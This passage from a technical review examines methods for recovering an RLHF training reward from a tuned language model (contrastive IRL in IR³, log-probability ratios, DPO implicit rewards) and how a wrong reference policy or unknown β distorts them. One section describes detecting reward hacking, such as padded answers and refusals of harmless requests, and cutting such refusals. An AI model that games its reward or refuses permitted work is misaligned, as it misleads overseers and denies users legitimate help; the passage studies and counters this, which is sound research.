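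The Imperial College group could test this with models it has already trained. It could pair text from the tuned Pythia 410M with text from the untuned Pythia 1B, recover a reward from those pairs, and compare it with the planted reward on responses from the 410M model. Retraining from the true starting checkpoint would then show how much the error from using the wrong reference model affects behaviour.

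## Experiments with planted rewards: contrasting tuned and untuned 7B models

The toxicity experiments planted narrow rewards, mostly in models with fewer than a billion parameters. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) planted five general-purpose reward models in a seven-billion-parameter model and tried to recover them from text alone. Their method, contrastive inverse reinforcement learning (C-IRL), is the first stage of IR³, a larger system for finding and repairing flaws in what RLHF taught a model. The analyst must be able to sample from the tuned model and an untuned baseline, but doesn't need either model's probabilities, the reward model or the training logs.

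### Picking out the tuned model's response

For each prompt, the analyst draws one response from the tuned model and K responses from the baseline. A network R_θ scores all K + 1 candidates, and a softmax turns the scores into the probability that the tuned model wrote candidate i:

P(i) = exp(R_θ(x,y_i)) / Σ_j exp(R_θ(x,y_j)).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right candidate, averaged over prompts. Beigi and colleagues use K = 4 by default, so a network that scores all five candidates equally has a loss of log 5, about 1.61. With K = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry loss that the Imperial College group used on pairs of texts, with α = 1.

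Machine-learning researchers call the loss InfoNCE, a name from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) already used a closely related method on a language model's own output, contrasting real text with text from a base language model to learn a correction to that model.

### What cancels and what does not

Beigi and colleagues prove that the scorer needs neither the partition function Z(x) nor the baseline's probabilities. Suppose the tuned model π wrote candidate i and the baseline π_0 wrote the others. The probability of seeing these candidates is then π(y_i|x) times the product of π_0(y_j|x) over all the others. Their proof assumes that π(y|x) = π_0(y|x)·exp(R(x,y))/Z(x), and substituting this gives

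exp(R(x,y_i))/Z(x) × the product of π_0(y_j|x) over all K + 1 candidates.

Only exp(R(x,y_i)) depends on i. The other factors are the same whichever candidate the tuned model wrote, so they cancel when Bayes' rule divides by the sum over candidates, leaving the softmax.

In the shop example, suppose the three candidates are "No", "Yes, probably" and "Yes, certainly". With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the softmax gives probabilities of 9, 24 and 67 per cent. These are correct, and computing them didn't require the reference policy's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

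Beigi and colleagues describe the result as independent of the baseline density, which is true only if the model that supplied the negatives is also the model from which training started. If some other model π_B wrote them, Bayes' rule gives each candidate a weight of π/π_B, and the best possible scorer is

s(x,y) = log(π(y|x)/π_B(y|x)) + c(x) = r(x,y)/β + log(π_ref(y|x)/π_B(y|x)) + c′(x),

where c(x) and c′(x) are constants for each prompt. The middle term is the reference error term with β̂ = 1. If the negatives for the shop model come from (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the correct answers to the training task change:

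| Candidate | Probability that the tuned model wrote it, right baseline | Same, wrong baseline |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 9% | 45% |
| "Yes, probably" | 24% | 36% |
| "Yes, certainly" | 67% | 19% |

A scorer that ranks "No" first now has the lowest possible loss, although the developers gave that answer the lowest reward.

This property comes from the loss and isn't specific to language models. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) prove that InfoNCE reaches its optimum exactly when the exponentiated score is proportional to the density of the positives divided by the density of the negatives. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* had already shown that this optimum is the same for any number of negatives, so drawing more negatives from the wrong baseline can't correct the error.

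The factor of proportionality is the usual lost constant, and it can differ between prompts. Leaving it free makes the learning problem easier. In *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, Ma and Collins (2018) show that a ranking objective, which picks the real sample out of a set, gives consistent estimates under weaker assumptions than an objective that classifies samples as real or noise. To fix the constant, an analyst can use the modification by Ryu and colleagues, which adds the possibility that none of the candidates is a real sample. The scorer then learns the log ratio itself, though this still sets the level only by convention.

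### β disappears between two equations

The second equation in Beigi and colleagues' paper gives the tuned policy as π_0·exp(R/β)/Z. Taking logarithms gives

R/β = log(π/π_0) + log Z.

The paper's third equation has the same right-hand side but R alone on the left. The appendix proof also starts from a policy without β, so from there on R stands for the training reward divided by β.

Beigi and colleagues then state in a corollary that the reward is identifiable up to a constant per prompt, and conclude that differences between rewards are uniquely identified. Both claims hold for r/β, but for the reward that the developers used, the differences are known only up to the unknown factor 1/β.

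The factor doesn't affect rankings, but it should have affected the retraining test. Suppose the shop model was trained with β = 0.5, so that it says "Yes, certainly" 80 per cent of the time. The best scorer returns 0, 2 and 4. Retraining on those scores with a penalty weight of 0.5 divides by β a second time, and the resulting model says "Yes, certainly" 97 per cent of the time. Retraining reproduces the original model only if the weight is 1.

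Beigi and colleagues retrained models on the recovered reward with the same PPO settings that produced the originals. If the original β was well below 1, the new models should have overshot, yet they earned slightly less of the planted reward than the originals. Something must have offset the recovered reward's inflated scale, perhaps reward normalization, early stopping, or an adaptive penalty weight. In a later stage of IR³, the PPO runs start with β = 0.1 and adapt it to keep the KL divergence near a target. Under that rule, an inflated reward leads to a larger β, so the recovered reward's scale hardly matters. If the planted-reward runs used the same rule, there was no single β to recover.

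### Estimating a ratio from samples

C-IRL is a case of density-ratio estimation, which infers the ratio of two probability distributions from samples of each. The main technique, according to *TokenRatio* (2026), is to train a classifier by logistic regression to tell the two sets of samples apart, then convert its predictions into a ratio.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that the technique typically works well when the KL divergence between the two distributions is below about 20 nats, but that above this the estimated ratio is often severely inaccurate. They call this problem a density chasm. A classifier can then be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the ratio poorly, because once its scores separate the two sets of samples, the samples hardly constrain how large the scores should be. More data helps little; in one of their examples,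 the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

Long responses easily reach a total difference of 20 nats. This takes 400 tokens if a tuned model differs from its reference by 0.05 nats per token, but only 40 if it differs from an unrelated baseline by 0.5 nats per token. A wrong baseline therefore changes what the scorer should learn and makes it harder to estimate.

The InfoNCE loss doesn't reveal when the two models are very far apart. Ryu and colleagues show that the divergence it measures can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates. With five candidates, the limit is 1.61 nats, whether the models are 5 or 500 nats apart.

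Unrelated models are also easy to tell apart for reasons that have little to do with reward. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a fine-tuned classifier identified with very high accuracy which model had written a response, and shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy.

Rhodes and colleagues address the chasm problem by building a chain of intermediate datasets, estimating the ratio between each pair of neighbours and multiplying the results. For an RLHF model, checkpoints saved during training would be natural intermediate steps, and the log ratios between successive checkpoints would add up to the one the analyst wants. Developers have such checkpoints, but an outside analyst usually doesn't. The problem remains a standard test for new methods. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) uses two normal distributions whose means differ by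 4 in every dimension, so they are 8 nats apart per dimension and pass the 20-nat mark with only three dimensions.

### Five planted rewards in Llama-2-7B

Beigi and colleagues used five existing reward models as planted rewards and Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, as the baseline. They trained a scorer with 98 million parameters on 50,000 contrastive pairs and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. They then compared the recovered reward with the planted one and retrained the baseline on the recovered reward:

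| Planted reward | Spearman correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Overlap of top 10% | KL after retraining | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 0.025 | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 0.021 | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 0.028 | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 0.023 | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 0.034 | 45.8% |

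The Spearman correlation measures how similarly the two rewards rank responses. Beigi and colleagues claim in their introduction a correlation of at least 0.89 in every configuration, but only Ultra-RM has a Spearman correlation that high. The Pearson correlations range from 0.86 to 0.91, and two of the five are below 0.89.

Even so, these experiments give the strongest results so far for recovering a reward from text. The planted rewards covered much more than toxicity, and the scorer's only training signal was which model wrote each response. The experiments also compare the scorer with the planted reward itself, whereas Joselowitz and colleagues used human labels.

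The three measures of agreement aren't independent evidence. If both rewards were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.9 would imply a pairwise accuracy of about 86 per cent. The two rewards' top tenths would overlap by only about 70 per cent, far below the reported 89 to 93 per cent. Either the scores are far from normal or the two rewards agree unusually well at the top.

Beigi and colleagues don't specify which responses they scored, which could matter a great deal. In a mixture of tuned and untuned responses, the tuned ones score higher on average under both rewards, so a scorer that detected only the tuned model's general style would show some correlation. If they pooled responses to different prompts, the lost constants should have weakened the agreement, unless the planted reward's level varied little between prompts.

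The experiment apparently used the right reference model, since according to the paper, RLHF started from the same model that supplied the negatives. However, Beigi and colleagues call this model supervised fine-tuned but cite the plain pre-trained Llama-2-7B, so it is unclear which one they used. If PPO had started from a fine-tuned copy while the negatives came from the plain model, the recovered reward would also include the effects of supervised fine-tuning. It seems more likely that they used one model for both and labeled it loosely.

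### How close the retrained models came

GPT-4 produced the win rates by comparing the retrained models' responses with those of the original models. Beigi and colleagues state in the introduction that all the rates are within 2 points of 50 per cent, but the rates for RM-Safe and ArmoRM-8B are further from 50 than that. The 95 per cent interval for ArmoRM-8B, 43.3 to 48.3 per cent, excludes 50.

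A rate of 50 per cent means only that GPT-4 preferred each model's responses equally often, though they interpret it as a sign that the outputs are indistinguishable. It could also happen if one model were more accurate and the other more polite. Their own training task would make a better test. A new scorer could be trained to pick the original model's response out of five candidates, with the retrained model writing the other four. If its accuracy stayed at 20 per cent, the level expected by chance, the two models would be hard to tell apart.

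The KL divergences look tiny until one compares them with the untuned model's. In a separate comparison, Beigi and colleagues report these figures:

| Model | KL from the original tuned model | Planted reward | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned baseline | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the tuned model's text | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Retrained on the C-IRL reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
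| DPO on the same kind of pairs | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Original tuned model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Retraining on the recovered reward achieved 94 per cent of the original gain in planted reward, slightly less than the 96 to 99 per cent that Beigi and colleagues claim, but removed only about half of the KL divergence between the untuned and the original tuned model. Some of the remaining difference in behaviour may be ordinary variation, because two PPO runs on the same planted reward would also differ. The KL divergence between two such runs would show how much of the difference to attribute to errors in the recovered reward.

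The unit of these values is uncertain, but they are more plausibly averages per token than totals per response. If 0.046 were in nats per whole response, Pinsker's inequality would limit the difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of responses to 15 percentage points, so the untuned model would have to win at least 35 per cent of comparisons. It won 18 per cent. If the values are per token, then over a 200-token response the retrained model would be about 5 nats from the original and the untuned model about 9.

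Some decimal points in the reported KL values may also be misplaced. The five KL values in the main results have margins of error between 0.02 and 0.04, as large as the values themselves. For the default setting, one appendix table gives a KL of 0.21, while three others give 0.021.

C-IRL clearly beat the imitation control, but the control may have been poorly trained. Even after training on the original model's text, it was almost as far from the original in KL as the untuned model was.

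DPO came closer than C-IRL, which Beigi and colleagues expected because DPO adjusts the policy directly. The algebra supports this expectation. When the preferred text comes from the tuned model π and the other text from π_0, DPO reaches its optimum at a policy proportional to π_0·(π/π_0)^(1/b), where b is DPO's own β. This policy equals π when b = 1. DPO and C-IRL therefore estimate the same ratio, but C-IRL then needs a PPO run to turn it back into a policy. However, C-IRL also produces a separate reward network that researchers can examine.

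### Using the recovered reward

The rest of IR³ uses this network to look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward model, such as by padding answers because long ones score well. Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses another network's internal activity as a sum of a few learned features, and compute how much each feature adds to the recovered reward. They flag features whose contribution on known hacked responses is more than two standard deviations above its usual average. They found 22 features for excessive length, such as restatement and needless caveats, and 19 for excessive refusal. The flagged features' combined contribution distinguished hacked responses from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91. Penalizing these features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. The method needs roughly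 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it mainly finds problems that the analyst already suspects. It also needs a suitable baseline, because negatives from an unusually terse model would make verbosity look rewarded.

No independent group appears to have published a replication or critique of IR³ by October 2026, though the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists it in its references. The closest later method, in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), also learns a reward by distinguishing two sources of text, in this case expert demonstrations and the current policy's responses. It aims to make a model behave like the experts, so it doesn't test whether an earlier reward can be recovered. The method compares responses only on features the practitioner chooses. An auditor could do the same to keep a scorer from relying on formatting or stock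 phrases, but would then miss any reward that involved them.

### What the ablations left fixed

Beigi and colleagues varied four aspects of C-IRL. Raising the number of negatives from 1 to 16 increased the Spearman correlation from 0.86 to 0.90 but made training 14 times slower. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, and doubling the data further did not improve it. A scorer with 24 million parameters reached 0.78 and one with 98 million reached 0.89, while a larger one did no better. Results were nearly the same with Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B as the backbone.

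All four experiments concern how well the scorer estimates the same log ratio. Changing the backbone also seems to leave that ratio unchanged, because the appendix describes the backbone as the source of the scorer's text features. If Mistral-7B had generated the negatives for a tuned Llama-2-7B, the experiment would have measured the damage from a wrong baseline.

Beigi and colleagues didn't vary β either. Training the original models at several fixed values of β would show whether the recovered gaps grow in proportion to 1/β, as the formula predicts. It would also show at which β the gaps become too small to measure with the available data. At β = 10 the gaps in the shop example shrink from 1 to 0.1, so measuring them with the same relative precision takes roughly 100 times as many samples.

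The correlation stops rising at about 0.89 however much data or capacity the scorer gets. Beigi and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the two models contains too little information for the scorer to do better. PPO may also have stopped short of the optimum, in which case the true log ratio wouldn't match the planted reward perfectly and no scorer could fully recover it. Llama-2-7B has public weights, and the group trained the tuned versions itself, so it could compute the log ratio of every test response directly and correlate that with the planted reward. A correlation near 0.89 would suggest that PPO causes the limit, while one near 1 would suggest that the scorer does.

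## Experiments that read the reward from log-probabilities, with and without the right reference

C-IRL estimates the log ratio from samples. An analyst who has the weights of both the tuned model and its reference can instead compute it directly, by running each model once on the response and subtracting the reference's log-probability from the tuned model's. This removes the sampling error, but the analyst still has to pick the right reference. Several experiments have changed the reference or left it out.

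Most of these experiments test whether a score computed from log-probabilities is useful, for example for picking the better of two answers. Such a test doesn't show whether the score matches the reward used in training. A score can pick good answers for reasons unrelated to that reward, and an accurate copy of a bad reward would often pick the worse answer.

### DPO models as judges of answers

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 80 reward models on prompts, each paired with a better and a worse answer. A model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing gives 50 per cent. For models trained with DPO, the score was the log ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The test needed only these probabilities, because β and Z(x) don't affect which answer scores higher.

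The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2, a DPO model, was right on 97.5 per cent of the ordinary chat items but only 52.8 per cent of the items from older collections of human preferences. The four models in the top 20 with "DPO" in their names scored between 49.5 and 55.7 per cent on those collections, whereas the dedicated reward models scored about 71 to 75 per cent. The models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't show that the log ratio caused the DPO models' lower scores.

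DPO fits β times the log ratio to the labellers' choices, so a DPO model's log ratio, computed with the right reference, is its training reward up to scale. If this log ratio has poor accuracy, the analyst has still recovered the right reward, but that reward generalizes badly.

DPO models fared better on a later benchmark, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), where they outperformed comparable classifiers. Liu, Yao and colleagues objected that earlier tests often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could succeed by recognizing the strong model's style. For most items, they had GPT-4o write both answers, and the worse one contained a subtle error. They also wrote each answer in concise, detailed and formatted versions. Skywork-Reward, a leading classifier, was right only 46.6 per cent of the time when the wrong answer had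 the more elaborate style.

The log ratio may do better on such items because it has a separate term for every token. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes an explanation of Schrödinger's cat wrong, but it lowered a classifier's score only from 4.48 to 4.47. A log ratio can change sharply at that one word, as it did at the inserted errors in the summary of the job offer.

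### Dropping the reference

Ten DPO models did clearly worse when Lambert and colleagues scored them without their reference models. When the reference model is unavailable, Liu and colleagues set π_ref to 1 for every response, which gives the same ranking as a uniform reference.

Length alone can make this score useless, because every extra token lowers a response's log-probability and there is no reference term to offset the drop. In *RM-Bench*, correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the concise version and 351 in the detailed version. If a model gave each token an average log-probability of −0.5, the detailed version would score about 155 nats lower, far more than most differences in content could make up.

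"Uniform" is ambiguous. If the assumed reference instead picks each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token adds 11.5 nats to the score, and long responses nearly always score higher than short ones. Neither assumption resembles a model that anyone would start RLHF from.

Dropping the reference can also reverse the ranking of responses of equal length. In the shop example with β = 10, the tuned probabilities rank all three pairs of answers wrongly because training moved the model only slightly from a reference that favoured "No". The log ratios rank all three pairs correctly.

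In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a tuned model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the models they tested did so for fewer than 60 per cent of pairs on common preference datasets. This is partly because, if the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, even a perfectly trained model may still favour it.

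Chen and colleagues also found that the models fell well short of what perfect training from the same references would achieve. They attribute this to the DPO loss, which is poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference. The loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, even if it remains the less probable of the two. A low score on this measure is weak evidence about the reward, because the log ratio to the reference may be higher for the preferred response even when its probability is lower.

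A score can sometimes be useful without the reference. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained log ratios to judge the steps of mathematical solutions and reported that in some cases they could leave out the reference when scoring. This works if the reference gives the candidate solutions similar probabilities, because its contribution is then nearly the same for all of them. An analyst can't assume similar probabilities for responses that differ in length or come from different models.

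### Rewards that depend on the exact words

Even with the right reference, the log ratio can be a misleading measure of reward. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model from the same language model, using the same preference pairs and Bradley–Terry loss. The explicit kind computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. The implicit kind uses β·log(π/π_ref) as the score, with the starting model as the reference.

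Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to generate them. This contradicts some researchers' earlier explanation for why such models do worse, which was that they must learn to do both. An implicit reward model can score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ, even if the probability of generating a correct response rises by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If the starting model almost never generates a correct answer, the trained model may not either.

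They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward model distinguished correct from incorrect routes 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit one, but it didn't generate a single correct route. This is a point in favour of recovering rewards from log-probabilities rather than samples, because the log ratio showed a strong preference for correct routes that couldn't be seen in the model's own output.

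Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit reward models to their use of token probabilities, which must sum to one. If training makes "certainly" more likely after "Yes", it can make "definitely" less likely, although the two words mean much the same here. An explicit reward model tends to raise the scores of both, because its internal representations of them are similar.

A theorem shows the problem in a simple setting where every response is a single token and training adjusts only the output weights, which turn the network's internal representation into token probabilities. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities depends only on those two tokens' weights, which training on other tokens doesn't change. The implicit rewards of two tokens that never appeared in training therefore stay equal, and accuracy on such pairs stays at 50 per cent. An explicit reward model can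 still rank these tokens correctly if their representations are well organized.

The effect was even stronger in an experiment with longer responses. Razin and colleagues trained four models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over those that disagree. Both kinds of reward model were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time, so the log ratio favoured disagreement almost every time.

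An analyst who scored those paraphrases would get the developers' preference backwards, even with the correct reference and β. Retraining from the reference wouldn't expose the error, because it would reproduce the original model along with its mistakes. The analyst can check for this by scoring several wordings of the same answer and distrusting any conclusion that changes with the wording.

Razin and colleagues then trained six models of one to eight billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions:

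| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
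| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The gap ranges from 47 points in favour of explicit reward models to 10 points in favour of implicit ones. Implicit reward models do worst when the task stays the same but the wording changes. Razin and colleagues leave open why these models do better when they are trained on general chat and then used to judge mathematics and code.

The reference doesn't explain the gap, since Razin and colleagues found that the gap remains when implicit reward models are trained without one. This is compatible with the *RewardBench* result. A model trained to score without a reference can adjust its probabilities during training, whereas removing the reference from a finished DPO model changes the score that training fitted.

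These experiments trained implicit reward models directly on preference pairs. PPO instead trains the model on its own responses, and an explicit reward model scores each one. Different wordings of an answer can therefore get separate scores, which may make reversals less common. But raising one token's probability still lowers the probability of others under PPO, so responses the model rarely writes may still get misleading log ratios.

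### A reward from a single model

Some experiments lose accuracy without a reference, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) present reference-free scoring as a principled method in *Generalist Reward Models*. They argue that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward, which they call endogenous.

Their argument starts from a form of IRL that looks for the Q-function that best explains an expert's behaviour. Under an entropy bonus of weight α, this means finding the policy that makes the expert's text most likely. Next-token prediction does exactly this, so Li and colleagues treat the model's logits as the Q-function. The reward for a token is then

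r̂(s,a) = α·log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′),

where V(s) is computed from the logits. Over a whole response, this adds up to α·log π(y|x) plus a constant for the prompt.

This is the ordinary inversion with a uniform reference, so everything the model learned in pretraining counts as reward. Li and colleagues accept this, arguing that responses that occur often in the training data deserve a higher reward.

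Li and colleagues assume that the people who wrote the training text were experts maximizing some true reward. From this they prove that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward improves on imitation. An imitator's small errors accumulate because each mistake leads to less familiar text, so its shortfall from the expert can grow with the square of the response length. After reinforcement learning, the upper bound on this shortfall grows only in proportion to length. They also report that their reward outperformed prompting a language model to act as a judge, and sometimes outperformed reward models trained on human preferences.

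They analyse only how well the endogenous reward compares pairs of responses, and don't claim to recover the expert's reward exactly, because many rewards lead to the same policy.

The untuned shop model gives its three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its endogenous reward is highest for "No", the most likely answer. Training the model on this reward, with a KL penalty of weight α towards its starting point, raises the probability of "No" from 50 to 66 per cent. Making the most likely answer even more likely helps if likely answers tend to be good ones.

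Li and colleagues also present some existing judges as special cases of their method. One judge gives a model a question and an answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This avoids the length problem, since the reward depends on only one token's probability. However, the answer is part of the prompt, so the term that depends only on the prompt differs between answers and no longer cancels. The derivation therefore doesn't justify comparing two answers this way, even if the judge works well in practice.

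A model that has only been pretrained has no separate training reward to recover. In an RLHF-tuned model, the endogenous reward combines what the developers rewarded with what the reference model already made likely. The endogenous reward may be a useful judge of answers in both cases, but an analyst couldn't tell from its performance as a judge which part came from RLHF.

### Progress advantage for agents

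*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the log ratio to judge agents, language models that act over many steps by calling tools or talking to users. The paper calls this ratio the progress advantage and computes it from five pairs of public models. In four pairs, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the reference is the base model, so the log ratio can include the effects of supervised fine-tuning and any other training between the base model and the final one. For Olmo 3, the reference is a later checkpoint, the model after DPO.

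#### Why the sum no longer collapses

For a model that only writes text, the log ratios multiplied by β sum to the total reward minus V(x), because the chosen token fixes the next state and the intermediate values cancel. When an agent calls a tool, the next state also depends on what the tool returns. The formula for one step becomes

β·log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s),

where E[V(s′)] is the average over possible results. The next step starts from the value of the result that actually occurred, which generally differs from this average, so the two don't cancel.

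For example, suppose an agent can either look up a shop's opening hours or guess. The lookup works half the time, and the agent earns 2 if it works and 0 if it fails. Guessing always earns 0.5. With β = 1 and a reference that chooses each option half the time, V(x) is 0.781. The log ratio for the lookup is 1 − 0.781 = 0.219, whether or not the lookup works. If the agent has no further choices, this is also the sum of the log ratios for the whole run. The total reward minus V(x) is 1.219 if the lookup works and −0.781 if it fails.

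The log ratio therefore reflects the agent's decision but not luck in the outcome, so further information about the reward is lost. A reward of 1 whether or not the lookup worked would have produced the same policy. Each tool result acts like a new prompt, with a reward level that can't be recovered from the agent's later choices.

Oh and colleagues prove that β times the log ratio equals the optimal advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), even when the environment's transitions are random. Because V includes the KL penalty, this advantage is not quite what they call it, the merit of an action compared with the average action under the optimal policy. Its average over the tuned model's own actions is β·KL(π‖π_ref), which is positive whenever the two models differ. Summing it therefore tends to favour longer runs, which is one reason to average per token instead.

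The proof assumes that the model is at an optimum of KL-regularized training. Oh and colleagues argue that it also covers algorithms that use clipping, which limits how far an update can change each action's probability. They show that if every probability stays within a small factor of the reference's, the KL divergence is small. But clipping normally limits changes relative to the policy that generated the latest samples, so many small updates can take the model far from the reference. A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that the log ratio equals an advantage. Oh and colleagues assume that public models are close to the optimum, and acknowledge that this is hard to test without the full training details.

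#### How useful the score is

In one test, agents attempted each task eight times, and the progress advantage selected one attempt. Averaged over four benchmarks, Gemma4-4B's success rate rose from 33.1 per cent with random selection to 38.8 per cent, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 54.7 to 62.1 per cent. A perfect selector would have reached 45.4 and 67.5 per cent, respectively. None of the three trained reward models exceeded 33.6 per cent for Gemma4-4B or 54.9 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B.

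These figures are somewhat optimistic because Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining token scores into a score for the whole attempt and reported the best one for each setting. With a single fixed combination, the method's average rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44, though that was still the best average among the selection methods. They chose the fixed combination using the same results, so an analyst working on a new task might do worse.

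The progress advantage also predicted whether customer-service agents would succeed. On airline tasks, its AUC was between 0.72 and 0.87 for the four models tested, and it beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge for three of them. On retail tasks, Sonnet did better for three of the four. The airline benchmark has only 50 tasks, and Oh and colleagues don't claim that their method's lead there is statistically significant in general.

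Across all eight combinations of model and task type, they also scored runs with each model's log-probability alone:

| Score | Average best AUC |
|---|---|
| Log ratio | 0.732 |
| Tuned model's log-probability only | 0.679 |
| Reference model's log-probability only | 0.695 |

Dropping the reference lowered AUC by about 5 points, but the reference alone predicted success slightly better than the tuned model alone. A base model's probabilities contain no information about what later training rewarded, yet they predicted success almost as well as the log ratio. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that a score reflects the training reward.

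In one airline example, an agent correctly refused to cancel a reservation, but the tuned model gave low log-probabilities to the agent's tool calls along the way, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary language. The reference also gave them low log-probabilities, so subtracting those made the tool calls' scores positive.

#### Swapping the reference

Oh and colleagues also replaced the base model with models made by merging the weights of Qwen3.5-9B and its base version. Simple averaging mostly made the predictions worse, but a merging method designed to reduce conflicts between the two sets of weights improved them over a wide range of mixtures. They recommend a reference that is neither too close to the tuned model nor too far from it. This is sensible for building a useful score, but the reference that gives the best predictions needn't be the one the developers used.

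To measure the effect of a wrong reference, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games, which made it the true reference. They sampled 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles and used the progress advantage to choose one. In Sokoban, where moves always have the intended effect, the chosen attempt succeeded on every puzzle when they used the true reference. When they used the base model Qwen2.5-3B instead, the success rate was only 4.1 points above random selection. Using the average of the base and final models' weights as the reference recovered about 60 per cent of the difference.

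This is the clearest demonstration so far of the harm from using the wrong reference. The true reference had been trained from the base model, but substituting the base model for it still lost most of the benefit in Sokoban. Oh and colleagues had to make the same kind of substitution in four of the five public pairs.

In FrozenLake, where a move has the intended effect only 80 per cent of the time, all three references gave similar improvements, far short of what a perfect choice would give. The log ratio doesn't measure whether a move happened to work, so it can't be used to identify attempts that succeeded by luck, even with the true reference.

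The Sokoban experiment measured success, but it could also test how faithfully the log ratio reproduces the training reward. The researchers know the reward the game gave for each attempt, so they could correlate it with the summed log ratios under each of the three references. A high correlation under the true reference and a low one under the base model would show directly how much the recovered reward depends on knowing which model training started from.

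## What published training recipes show about the reference policy and its strength

The inversion assumes one reference policy, one β and a training run that reached its optimum. Recent recipes break at least one of these assumptions, and some break all three. A few of these departures only change the scale of the recovered reward, but others add terms that no choice of β̂ can remove.

### Several stages, several rewards

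Developers usually train a model in several stages after pretraining. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, reproduces these stages for Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It fine-tunes the 7B base model on demonstrations, applies DPO with β = 5 to Olmo's published fine-tuned checkpoint, and runs 450 steps of GRPO from Olmo's published DPO checkpoint. Each stage therefore has its own reference policy.

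Suppose stage i starts from π_{i−1}, uses reward r_i and strength β_i, and reaches its optimum π_i. Its log ratio is then r_i/β_i plus a constant per prompt. Adding up the stages gives

log(π_n/π_0) = r_1/β_1 + r_2/β_2 + … + r_n/β_n + a constant per prompt.

An analyst who compares the final model with the base model recovers this weighted sum of rewards. Stages with smaller β get more weight, regardless of the developers' priorities. If developers reward helpfulness with β = 0.1 and then brevity with β = 0.02, a unit of brevity reward counts five times as much as a unit of helpfulness reward. A response that gained 1 unit in the helpfulness stage and lost 0.2 in the brevity stage has a log ratio of zero, so it looks as if neither stage affected it. Supervised fine-tuning has no explicit reward, but it also contributes a log ratio, which looks like a reward for resembling the demonstrations.

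Olmo's published checkpoints let an analyst compare each training stage with the one before it. When only a model's base and final versions are public, the analyst can't separate the effects of the individual stages.

β can also have different units in different recipes. *WildTrace* used a β of 5 for DPO, which is fifty times as strict as the default of 0.1 used by Rafailov and colleagues if the units are the same. But some versions of DPO divide each log ratio by the length of the response before multiplying by β. In those versions, a β of 5 would be equivalent to 0.05 for a whole response of 100 tokens and 0.0125 for one of 400, so the analyst would need a different β̂ for every length.

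### References that move

The reference policy may change even within one training stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, explains that training may take thousands of steps and move the policy far from its starting point. DeepSeek therefore periodically replaced the reference policy with the latest policy.

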